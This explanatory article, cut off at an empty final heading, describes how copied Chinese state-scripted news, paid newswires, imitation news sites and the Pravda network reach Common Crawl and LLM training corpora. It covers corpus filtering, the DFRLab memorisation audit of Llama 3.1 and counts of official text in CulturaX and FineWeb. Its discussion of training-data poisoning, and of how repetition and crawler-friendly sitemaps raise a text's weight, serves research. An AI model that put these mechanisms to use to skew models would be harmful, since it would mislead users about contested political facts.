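# How Copied Official Text in Web Crawls Affects What Language Models Say in Different Languages

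## Web crawls, training text and official commentary

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on huge amounts of writing, much of it from the public web, which holds a good deal of material that governments wrote, scripted or selected for publication. Newspapers, portals and private websites reprint some of this material word for word, so copies can end up in the training text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the companion site to a 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that such material already influences what models say about politics, and that the influence shows most in the language of the country concerned.

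### Learning by prediction

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that takes a run of words and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model puts a probability of 0.44 on "all" and 0.33 on "the". To produce text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. (The real units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

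A model answers questions in the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text contains many such questions with their answers. It answers a question about a government's record by the same process, but the training text may contain several rival answers.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network predicts each next word in a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the words that came next slightly more probable. The usual penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability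 the model gave to the correct word. Training reduces the sum of these penalties over the corpus.

That sum is why repetition matters. Suppose the words "The reform was a" occur four times in a corpus, three times before "success" and once before "failure". If the model gives "success" the probability *p* and "failure" the probability 1 − *p*, the total penalty is −3 log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* matches the frequency of "success", 3/4. If six more websites reprint one of the favorable articles, the count becomes nine to one and the best value of *p* rises to 9/10, even though nobody has reported a new fact or made a new argument.

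Real networks do not keep a table of counts, so the arithmetic shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Long contexts rarely recur exactly, so a network has to generalize from similar passages. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that is repeatedly trained on "he" after "The professor said that" might come to associate professors only with men. Only experiments can show how far the tenth copy of an editorial moves the answer to a differently worded question. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that pretraining typically makes only one pass or a few passes over the corpus. A document with a single copy therefore appears once or a few times in training, and one with a hundred surviving copies appears a hundred times as often.

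### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, later stages that give the model a particular manner and rules. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then steers the model toward answers that people rate more highly, and many developers add reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

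Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, while instruction tuning may involve hundreds of thousands of questions and answers. Developers write or select the post-training material with some care, but for pretraining they mostly collect existing text, and nobody could read more than a small fraction of it. If a company wants its assistant to present several sides of a political dispute, post-training is the natural place to teach that.

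The argument about official text concerns pretraining. Commercial assistants also go through post-training, which could weaken, hide or conceivably strengthen any effect of that text. An outsider who questions the finished assistant sees only the combined result of both stages.

### Common Crawl and the corpora made from it

Few organizations can afford to copy the web themselves. Penedo and colleagues name OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that run their own crawlers, but many other model developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and provides them for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages.

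Each crawl is a non-random sample of the web. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file site owners can use to tell automated visitors to stay out, and prioritizes pages near the web's well-connected core. Common Crawl also acknowledges that its data has always leaned toward English.

Many language models have nonetheless been trained on the archive. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive, and puts the archive's share of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 at more than 80%. Companies seldom disclose what their current models are trained on, so public corpora made from Common Crawl are the closest substitute that outside researchers can inspect. Findings about these corpora apply to commercial models only by inference.

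Raw crawl data is full of menus, advertisements and gibberish. Corpus builders extract the readable text and then usually take three steps, in varying order:

- **Language identification:** a classifier estimates the language of each page, and builders discard pages for which its confidence is too low.
- **Filtering:** builders drop pages that fail simple tests, such as having too few words, too much repetition or an address on a blocklist.
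- **Deduplication:** builders search for identical or nearly identical text, often with MinHash, which estimates overlap from short numerical signatures, and remove the surplus copies.

The builders of the main public corpora describe none of these steps as testing for political slant or government authorship. The blocklists cover subjects such as pornography and hacking. Ordinary, well-formed prose does well on several of the quality tests, and one common test removes documents whose wording differs too much from Wikipedia's. A professionally edited dispatch from a state news agency should pass most of these filters easily.

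Four corpora matter most here. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) introduced mC4, which was created at Google to train a multilingual model. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) merged mC4 with OSCAR, another multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and cleaned the result again, which left 6.3 trillion tokens. FineWeb, built by Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, contains 15 trillion tokens of English. Its sequel, *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), contains 5 billion documents, drawn from the roughly 60% that FineWeb's English test had rejected.

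| Corpus | Raw material | Languages | Language test |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 71 monthly Common Crawl scrapes | 101 | One classifier, at least 70% confidence |
| CulturaX | mC4 and four releases of OSCAR | 167 | For mC4 pages, two classifiers must agree |
| FineWeb | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | English | English score of at least 0.65 |
| FineWeb2 | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | 1,868 pairs of language and script | Threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, set separately for each language |

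Corpora hold far more text in some languages than in others, and developers often correct for this when training models. Xue and colleagues sampled examples from each language in proportion to its number of pages raised to the power 0.3. Under that rule, a language with one hundredth as many pages as another supplies about a quarter as many training examples, so each of its pages is used about 25 times as often. A government whose outlets write much of the web text in a small language could benefit from such a rule without knowing about it.

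### What counts as state-coordinated media

State-coordinated media is news text that a government writes, scripts or selects, wherever it is published. The clearest case is the scripted article, for which the authorities supply wording that several outlets print nearly unchanged. Such an article is still state-coordinated when a commercial news portal or a personal blog carries it.

Most existing classifications start from the outlet. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sorts state and public media into seven types according to whether the government controls their funding, governance and editorial decisions. The government controls funding if direct state support makes up at least half of the annual budget. It controls governance if it is the majority owner or if political appointees make up a majority of the board. Editorial control, the hardest of the three to assess, exists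 when journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently.

Under the editorial test, independent public broadcasting does not count as state-coordinated media because its journalists decide what to report and how to word it, even though the broadcaster may be publicly funded or state-owned. At the opposite end, State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) describes state-controlled outlets as fully subordinate to the authorities. Some outlets fall between the two and are harder to classify, especially "captured" private media, which have no official state owner but still follow a government line. The Matrix gives the example of Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation.

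Usage of the term "state media" varies, which affects what researchers count. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) use it for outlets ranging from the BBC to Russia's RT, then separate editorially independent outlets from controlled ones. They find articles by web address, selecting pages in the FineWeb corpora that come from a list of known outlets. Waight and colleagues instead look for shared wording by comparing documents' 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive words. Searching by address misses official articles on unrelated websites, while searching by wording misses articles written by a state newspaper's own staff that resemble nothing in the researchers' reference collection. Outlet labels can also change while the archived text stays the same. State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent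 to controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to pages from every year since 2013.

Covert influence sites differ from state-coordinated media. Their operators hide who is behind them, often by posing as independent or local news organizations, and may publish with search engines or AI systems in mind. State-coordinated media usually needs no disguise, since governments produce it mainly to inform, persuade or manage human readers. Any effect on models may be a by-product. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the *Nature* paper's researchers, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence model output in the past, but predicts that they will try in future if they are not already doing so.

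### What a model's "values" are

Some questions, such as "Is China an autocracy?" or whether a leader has governed well, can't be answered without making a value judgment. In this context, people use "a model's values" to mean the stance of its answers to such questions. The term doesn't imply that the model has convictions, since its answers can lean one way even if it believes nothing.

Researchers usually measure favorability, or how positively an answer portrays a government, its leaders or its institutions. Either human raters or another model can score it. Because a model picks its words by probability, its answers to the same question may be more or less favorable each time, so researchers look for a tendency across many answers. Favorability is also distinct from accuracy, since an answer can flatter a government by leaving things out even if every sentence in it is true.

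### The causal claim

In *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, UC San Diego's release about the study, the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes the mechanism in three steps: states shape the information environment, that environment shapes training data, and training data shapes what models produce. For text that spreads by copying, it helps to divide the mechanism into five steps.

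1. **The text is copied.** Other outlets and websites reprint official wording. Evidence for this comes from matching texts across sites, because a large output on government websites would not show that anyone else had carried it.
2. **The copies are crawled.** Crawlers reach the pages and store them. Copies that exist only inside apps, or on sites that turn crawlers away, never get that far.
3. **The copies are kept.** They survive language identification, filtering and deduplication. If deduplication reduces five hundred reprints to one document, the reprinting has added almost nothing to the weight of the text.
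4. **The text is learned.** Training on it changes the model's predictions. The most direct test is to train two versions of one model that differ only in the added text. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed commercial model, so they check whether it can complete distinctive official phrases. Success suggests that the model met the wording in training but does not show that the wording changed its stance.
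5. **The effect is expressed mainly in the text's own language.** A model predicts each word from the words before it, and a question in Chinese makes Chinese continuations likely, so Chinese training text should bear on the answer most directly. Researchers can test this by putting the same question in two languages and comparing the answers.

Each link needs its own evidence, because any of them could fail while the others hold. A corpus might contain millions of official documents that barely affect the model. A model could also describe a government more favorably in that country's language without having learned anything from copied articles. Censorship could produce the same gap by removing criticism from the web, leaving fewer unfavorable sentences to learn from. The Good Authority article treats this as part of the influence of state media control. The gap could also arise because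 post-training differs between languages or because a translated question carries a different connotation.

Good Authority acknowledges that none of its studies could prove the claim alone and bases its case on the combination. The studies also used different data and models. The team counted copies in CulturaX, ran its training experiment on Llama-2-13b, a small open model from Meta, and questioned commercial assistants whose training data nobody outside the companies has seen. Combining the results therefore requires assuming that CulturaX resembles the companies' training data and that a small model responds to official text much as a large one does.

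## How official text spreads across unrelated websites and into crawls

A scripted article in China typically begins with an order from the Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the media, and a text from a state outlet such as the Xinhua news agency. Newspapers print the text, and then portals and other websites copy it. A single text can end up at dozens of web addresses, and a crawler treats each one as a separate page.

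### Scripted news in Chinese newspapers

Newspapers everywhere share some material voluntarily, so identical wording doesn't prove that anyone gave an order. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*. The four researchers also worked on the later *Nature* paper. Their main dataset contained over 11 million articles published by 46 local party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022.

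*Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), explains that the researchers looked for similar articles that appeared in at least 10 of the 46 papers on the same day. Ordinary shared material, such as weather reports and soccer news, rarely forms clusters that large. The researchers then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives from China Digital Times, a website that collects them. The directives are direct evidence that papers were ordered to run scripts, but they can hardly cover every script from eleven years of almost daily use, so the researchers infer the other orders from the pattern. The ten-paper threshold also leaves out any script that only a few papers carried.

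On 90% of days, the vast majority of party newspapers ran at least some scripted material. The scripted share of their articles rose from 6.1% in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. On their front pages, SCCEI reports a rise from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. For commercial papers, SCCEI's brief gives the increase as 2% to 4% in one place and 4% to 6% in another. Newspapers also changed the scripts less over time. Scripts were more common around sensitive political events, such as party congresses. SCCEI puts the peaks in party papers above 50% of articles, while the study's abstract gives 30% for major newspapers.

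Party papers published fewer articles as the decade went on. If their output fell by more than about 22%, the number of scripted articles fell even though their share of the total rose. The study therefore shows that scripts made up a larger share of the news, but not necessarily that the number of copies added to the web grew each year.

Scripts covered many topics besides ideology. They accounted for 40.6% of articles on diplomacy and about a fifth of those on national politics, but also 9.8% of articles on crises and 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood issues. One script from May 2012 was a factual-sounding report on heavy rain and the response to it. A filter that looked for political slogans would probably miss it, and a model trained on it would learn the official account of an event rather than an opinion about the government.

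The early weeks of COVID-19 are an extreme case. In a wider set of 708 newspapers, the researchers found fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease for most of the period before Wuhan's lockdown on January 23, 2020, and nearly all of them were scripted. After the lockdown, the count settled at 10,000 to 15,000 a day. Even when scripts make up a small share of all newspaper articles, they can supply almost all the coverage of a particular event at a particular time.

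### How portals and other websites pick up the copies

Scripted articles spread beyond newspapers to online news portals. Between 2012 and 2019, about 10% of the news headlines on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular Chinese portal, linked to scripted articles, or two to three a day. Smaller sites then copy from the large portals. *From platform carnival to official discourse*, an article on Chinese online news, cites research on more than a thousand portals, which found that a story from a small portal could spread across the whole network once the major ones reposted it.

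Regulation also limits what websites can copy. Websites in China may legally republish news only from sources on a list kept by the country's internet regulator, which excludes foreign media and ordinary social media accounts. According to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, the August 2025 list has 1,456 entries, up from 340 in 2016. These are 286 central-level sources, 1,074 provincial-level sources and 96 government platforms, such as the official WeChat account of Shenzhen's city government. The regulator removed Caixin, a well-regarded news outlet, in 2021.

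The list means that a school or company that wants to carry news on its website has to choose from much the same official sources as a large portal, though it doesn't force anyone to republish anything. Local governments can repost central news, and some of their own accounts are approved sources. Copying an approved article also takes less work than writing one and is safer than using an unapproved source, so official wording can spread widely without a separate order for each copy.

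Official text also spreads through Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the *Nature* paper's companion site, lists two reference collections that the team compared with CulturaX: the app's articles and scripted articles from the newspaper research. A match with the app shows that much of the same wording was also on a web page that a crawler could fetch. It doesn't show that a crawler accessed the app, or that a website copied from the app rather than from a newspaper.

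Brandon Stewart, who worked on both studies, says in UC San Diego's release that official text recirculates through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until its phrasing looks like part of the general information environment. Only about 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news domains.

### Paid newswires and imitation news sites

Abroad, Beijing cannot order newspapers to print its articles, but anyone can pay for distribution. Companies routinely use press-release wires, which send one announcement to many websites. Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023), in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services*, traced how pro-China articles traveled along the same channels. The researchers work for Mandiant, a cybersecurity company owned by Google, and the route they describe runs roughly as follows:

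1. An article appears on Times Newswire or World Newswire, which both call themselves press-release services.
2. The same article appears on subdomains of real American news outlets. Mandiant found 32 such subdomains, all running on infrastructure linked to FinancialContent, a company that supplies stock and financial news. By one account, its material sometimes goes up without approval or review.
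3. A fake news site publishes the article again and cites the American outlet as its source. In one case it cited a subdomain of the *Arizona Republic*, where the article credited Times Newswire.

Mandiant saw no sign that anyone had hacked the news outlets. In a web crawl, text from an anonymous wire service also appears at an established newspaper's address. A corpus builder who judged pages by their domain would have little reason to discard that copy.

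Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) describes at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, attributes them to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen, partly because two of the sites shared an advertising account with the firm's own website. Most of their content was harmless. The sites copied articles from real local media, mixed in commercial press releases, and occasionally added a word-for-word copy of an article from the Global Times or CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. Operators routinely deleted articles attacking Beijing's critics some time after publication, but a crawler that copied an article before it was deleted would still have it in its archive.

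*Baybridge. Anatomy of a chinese information influence ecosystem* (Charon, 2025), a study for the French defense research institute IRSEM, gives clearer proportions. Charon's team collected the latest 1,000 articles from each of twelve French-targeted sites in the network and found that 77% came from one source website and another 13% directly from Times Newswire. In a separate sample of 1,000 Times Newswire articles, less than 5% were propaganda pieces, usually from CGTN or the Global Times, but most of the network's sites reproduced those pieces, usually on the same day and always in English, whatever language their supposed readers spoke. Language identification would therefore put copies from a "French" site in the English part of a corpus, where there is far more other text.

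In 2024 Google grouped several such operations under the name Glassbridge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* lists four firms. The largest, Haixun, hosted over 600 inauthentic news sites, another hosted over 200, and the other two hosted over 100 each. Google has blocked more than 1,000 of the sites from its search results since 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*, but this does not directly affect what an independent archive such as Common Crawl collects. The network's extent is also uncertain. *Glass Onion*, a report by Graphika, a company that analyzes online influence campaigns, finds that more than four Chinese firms are involved.

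Hardly anyone seems to read these sites. Citizen Lab found that even some of the more popular ones averaged about 50 visitors a day. Part of the intended audience may be the paying clients. Charon describes a 2022 article published on Chinese platforms that celebrated coverage of a district of the city of Jinan by 26 British and French media outlets. The outlets it named were all in Haimai's "political propaganda" packages. A crawler may still collect a site that people ignore. Unless someone filters the site out, its text counts as much in a corpus as text from a site with a million readers.

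### Text for readers and text for models

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape the answers of certain language models. This is an inference, but a reasonable one given how much text the network publishes. Chatbots can also find Pravda pages through live web search, so when tests show them repeating Kremlin narratives, the source may be either training data or search. A developer can block a domain from search at any time, but DFRLab argues that text a model has already absorbed in training can be removed only by retraining the model.

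Chinese official scripts, by contrast, address domestic readers, and the practice was well established before chatbots became popular. They also require a different defense. Pravda's operators publish on domains that researchers can list and developers can exclude, but Chinese official text is spread over portals, local government pages and other sites that also carry useful material, so excluding all those domains would remove a large amount of ordinary Chinese writing. The Glassbridge sites share features with both. They are planted, and often easy to list once someone has exposed them, but there is little sign that their builders were originally targeting language models, and at least some of the business seems to be selling the appearance of foreign coverage.

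### What decides whether a crawler stores a page

A crawler finds pages by following links from other pages or by reading a sitemap, a file in which the site's owner lists the site's page addresses. A sitemap makes a large site much easier to collect quickly. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, which other crawlers can ignore, and favors well-connected pages.

Web crawls evidently reach official Chinese sites. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow China's information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. A single archived page was enough for a domain to count, so the result doesn't show how much content Common Crawl holds from each one.

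A page stored in a crawl may not contain the article. When a browser opens a web address, the server sends a file of HTML, the code that structures a page. On many sites this file already includes the article, but on others it holds little more than a frame and a JavaScript program that the browser has to run before the text appears. Common Crawl saves the raw HTML and doesn't run JavaScript, so it misses the article on these sites. The address still appears in the archive's index, so anyone who counted only addresses would count the page as a copy of the article.

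### The DFRLab audit

In April 2026 DFRLab published an audit that traced text from several influence operations from Common Crawl into a language model. The researchers first searched the archive for pages from each operation. They then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the article's text. Base models lack the post-training that tends to hide what a model would otherwise reproduce. DFRLab chose this one because few base models of its size are public. Its training data ends in December 2023, so it is old by current standards.

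| Material | What Common Crawl held | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible, since most articles are newer than the model |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 archived copies from 2023 | Almost verbatim |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No reproduction |
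| Glassbridge sites | Many pages, but no article text in those DFRLab checked | No reproduction |
| CGTN press release, March 2023 | Machine-readable text | Almost verbatim |

The Pravda figures show how fast a site can enter the archive. DFRLab attributes this partly to how the network set up its robots.txt and sitemap, and suggests that the crawler had also begun to rank the domain more highly. The sitemap grew even faster, so Common Crawl was collecting only part of what the site published. DFRLab's evidence is not enough to support its conclusion that this much propaganda will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Even if all 40,000 articles were in the same monthly crawl, they would make up only about one page in 50,000. They could matter more on a narrow subject with few other pages, but DFRLab didn't measure their share of the pages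 on any subject, and it had no suitable model on which to test the effect.

Glassbridge failed because its pages load their articles with JavaScript. But DFRLab only spot-checked several pages, so the finding may not extend to every related site. The *PAPERWALL* sites, which belong to one of the Glassbridge firms, were all built on WordPress, a publishing system that normally puts the article in the HTML.

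Press releases on Glassbridge domains didn't have the JavaScript problem either. The CGTN release promoted a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, timed to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy. Llama reproduced it almost word for word and still gave the correct title, "The Legacy of War", when the researchers changed the model's settings. It also completed the phone numbers and addresses of Glassbridge-linked PR firms. But CGTN had sent the release through PR Newswire, a large commercial wire, so the test doesn't show whether the model learned it from a Glassbridge site or another copy.

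The RT case is the clearest example of state media text reaching a model. DFRLab thinks the 17 archived copies are the likely reason Llama could complete the article. Common Crawl can archive the same page again in a later crawl, so the 17 copies may come from fewer than 17 websites. Meta may also have obtained the text elsewhere. The link between the number of copies and Llama's ability to complete the article remains a plausible guess, because the case covers only one article and has no comparison group of similar articles that Common Crawl had archived only once or twice.

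Doppelgänger's site had several hundred times as many archived pages as the RT article, yet DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of the site's material. Meta deduplicates, filters and scores its data for quality before training, and could have discarded the pages at any of those steps. A text's presence in Common Crawl therefore doesn't show that a particular model was trained on it. DFRLab's result also doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on the pages, because a model can learn something from a page it was trained on once or twice without being able to reproduce it.

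## How much official text the corpora contain

DFRLab's audit traced particular texts into Common Crawl. Estimates of how much official text a whole corpus contains depend heavily on the counting method. Matching documents by wording gives 1.64% for the Chinese part of CulturaX, while looking up the web addresses of state media gives 0.2% for the Chinese part of FineWeb2. Counting tokens, a method designed to find spam, gives no figure for official text, but it shows how much junk a corpus contains before cleaning, which affects any percentage calculated for official text.

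### Matching wording

Waight and colleagues compared 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX with their two reference collections. These contain 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app, according to *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, an account of the study by the free-expression group Blueprint for Free Speech.

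Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the researchers used a program named pkuseg to split each document into words. They then listed the document's 5-grams and turned them into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each 5-gram. Their measure of overlap between two vectors, as *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains, was cosine similarity. If the entries are simple counts, the formula is:

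similarity(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ ÷ (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times the 5-gram *i* occurs in documents A and B. The top of the fraction grows with every 5-gram the documents share, and the bottom corrects for their length. The result is 0 when they share no 5-grams and 1 when they contain the same ones in the same proportions. If no 5-gram occurs twice within a document, the formula reduces to the number of shared 5-grams divided by the square root of the product of the two documents' total 5-gram counts.

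Suppose an official text reads "The meeting stressed the need to maintain social stability" and a web page reads "The meeting stressed the need to improve rural roads". Each has nine words and therefore five 5-grams. They share two, "the meeting stressed the need" and "meeting stressed the need to", so their similarity is 2 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.4. If the page instead repeats the official sentence but changes "the need" to "a need", the similarity is only 0.2, because the changed word occurs in four of the five 5-grams and only one still matches.

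A document counts as a match if its similarity to at least one article in either collection is 0.2 or more. A 400-word script contains 396 5-grams. A web page of the same length reaches the threshold if it shares 80 of them, which it can do by copying a single 84-word passage. A page that contains the whole script counts as a match even if the page is 25 times as long.

A match therefore shows that a page contains a good deal of official wording, but the page may not be a copy of an official article. A critical essay that quotes a long passage from a speech could also match, and on a very short page a stock phrase or two might be enough. The method also misses official articles that resemble nothing in the two collections and those that have been reworded. Changing every fifth word of a script, for example, leaves none of its 5-grams intact. False matches raise the percentage and missed articles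 lower it, so the true share could be higher or lower than the result.

The researchers found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is an average of more than four for every article in the collections, although the number probably varies widely between scripts that were copied often and articles that nobody reprinted. The match rate also differed among the five web-crawl datasets that make up CulturaX, and was highest in the part from mC4, at 2.1%.

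The researchers found that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia and about 16 times the share from Baidu. Good Authority describes Chinese Wikipedia as a more independent source on Chinese news and politics, so the comparison suggests that official wording is far more common than text from a major alternative. But the researchers counted official wording wherever it appeared, while they counted Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site, even though other websites copy it too. Developers also often add Wikipedia to their training data directly, so its share of a web crawl is a poor guide to its share of what a model learns from.

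Match rates were much higher for political subjects. The researchers tagged documents that contained certain keywords, such as Xi Jinping's name, and calculated a match rate for each keyword. The highest, 24%, was for keywords about plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee. (UC San Diego puts the peak at 23%.) An answer about a plenum probably depends more on text about plenums than on the millions of pages about cooking or phones, so 24% is a better guide than 1.64% for such a question. However, 24% is the highest of the keyword rates, and it is high partly because a plenum's official communiqué contains the keywords, so each copy counts both as a document on the subject and as a match.

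The researchers also report that documents from government domains make up 1.65% of CulturaX's Chinese part. This figure is almost identical to the match rate, but it counts every page at an address ending in gov.cn or chinacourt.org (a court website), whatever the page says. It also covers only 141.1 million documents, because two of the five datasets lack reliable web addresses.

The overlap between the two groups must be small. The 12% of matches from known government or news domains amount to at most about 370,000 documents, while there are about 2.3 million government pages, so at least five in six government pages match neither collection. Many of these are probably notices, forms and local announcements, which are official but don't count as state-coordinated media because they aren't news. If "official text" included every government page as well as every match, its share would be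 roughly 3%, assuming that government pages are about as common among the documents without reliable addresses as among the rest.

### Counting pages by web address

Li and colleagues covered far more countries by searching for pages by outlet instead of by wording. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to get the web address of each newspaper, channel and agency on State Media Monitor's list, then checked the answers by hand. This produced 1,183 addresses from 173 countries. They extracted every page in FineWeb and FineWeb2 from those domains, then dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 pages and languages with fewer than 100,000 pages from all sources combined.

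The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million if each web address is counted once. About two-thirds of the articles are in English. The totals include independent public broadcasters, so they do not measure propaganda alone. The United States has the most English pages, with 15.7 million, followed by Russia with 8.26 million.

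#### The controlled share in English

State media's share of FineWeb's English pages rose from 0.36% in 2013 to a peak of 0.6% in early 2017, then fell to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. Multiplying the two percentages puts controlled outlets at about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013, 0.39% in early 2017 and 0.18% in 2025, so their share of the corpus was only slightly higher in 2025 than in 2013.

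Li and colleagues find two abrupt shifts with different causes. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. In late 2024 the number of controlled pages changed far less than the number of independent pages, which fell several-fold, a drop they attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers. Such withdrawals alone can greatly increase the controlled share. If a crawl has 60 controlled and 40 independent pages, and publishers withdraw 35 of the independent ones, the controlled share rises from 60% to 92%.

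The figures also depend on the labels, since the 2025 classification puts Voice of America and its sister stations in the controlled group for every year. Those stations account for most of the 58.3% of American pages in the controlled group, or about 9 million pages. Under the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%, but the final figure is lower than under the 2025 labels.

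*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) also supports the explanation about blocking. It covers the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy. Of these outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. The blocking rate was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% among those rated mixed and 3.7% among those rated low. In FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025.

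This evidence is indirect, since a low accuracy rating is different from state control and GPTBot is not Common Crawl's crawler. However, similar shares of the million most visited websites block the two crawlers, 10.6% for GPTBot and 9.5% for Common Crawl's. A newspaper that sells subscriptions or licenses its articles also plausibly has more reason to refuse crawlers than an outlet that a government pays to reach as many people as possible.

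Blocking a crawler doesn't remove pages it has already stored. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl. A developer who trains on every snapshot since 2013 therefore still gets a lot of older independent journalism. The imbalance should be worst for recent events, which only the latest snapshots cover.

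#### Shares by language

State media makes up a much larger share of the data in some small languages than in English. The table gives examples from FineWeb2. The last column shows the proportion of state media pages that came from controlled outlets. The other pages aren't always from independent outlets, because some outlets have no label.

| Language | All pages | Share from state media | Controlled part of that share |
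|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The percentages are high mostly because there is little other text in those languages. Uyghur's 17.8% is about 30,000 pages, while Russian's 1.0% is about 7 million. A model still has to learn Uyghur from whatever Uyghur text exists, so a few outlets could strongly influence what it learns. Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, has almost the same share as Belarusian, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasting.

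The figures for a language combine the outlets of every government that publishes in it. For Uyghur, they could include Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster that has published in Uyghur and is classed as controlled in the 2025 labels. Its reporting on Xinjiang has been highly critical of the Chinese government, so the controlled pages in Uyghur may not all give Beijing's view.

State media from all countries makes up 0.2% of FineWeb2's Chinese pages, or about 1.3 million pages, and nearly a quarter of these come from independent outlets. China's own outlets have 419,000 pages in FineWeb2 across all its languages, so they can supply at most 0.07% of the Chinese pages. They have more than five times as many English pages in FineWeb, 2.35 million. Li and colleagues warn that such differences may partly reflect how FineWeb and FineWeb2 crawl and filter the web, so the ratio is weak evidence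 of how much Chinese outlets publish for each audience.

The figure for China is probably so low partly because the list of addresses leaves out many Chinese outlets. The list has 1,183 addresses for all 173 countries, while China's internet regulator alone approves 1,456 news sources for republication. An international list that focuses on major outlets will miss most of the county newspapers, provincial portals and government accounts that carry central news. The 0.07% also excludes any copy on a company's or school's website, however faithful.

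#### Domains that comply with censorship

Ahmed and colleagues also searched by web address and found content from 325 of 326 censorship-compliant Chinese domains in Common Crawl. They took their list from Citizen Lab's earlier work on search censorship, where the domains are labeled "authorized" in the data files.

They looked for "sanitized content", their term for text that remains after censors have deleted or altered material and writers have censored themselves. This category is much wider than state-coordinated media. It includes a soccer report on a commercial site that complies with censorship rules, even if no official had anything to do with the wording.

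### Counting tokens

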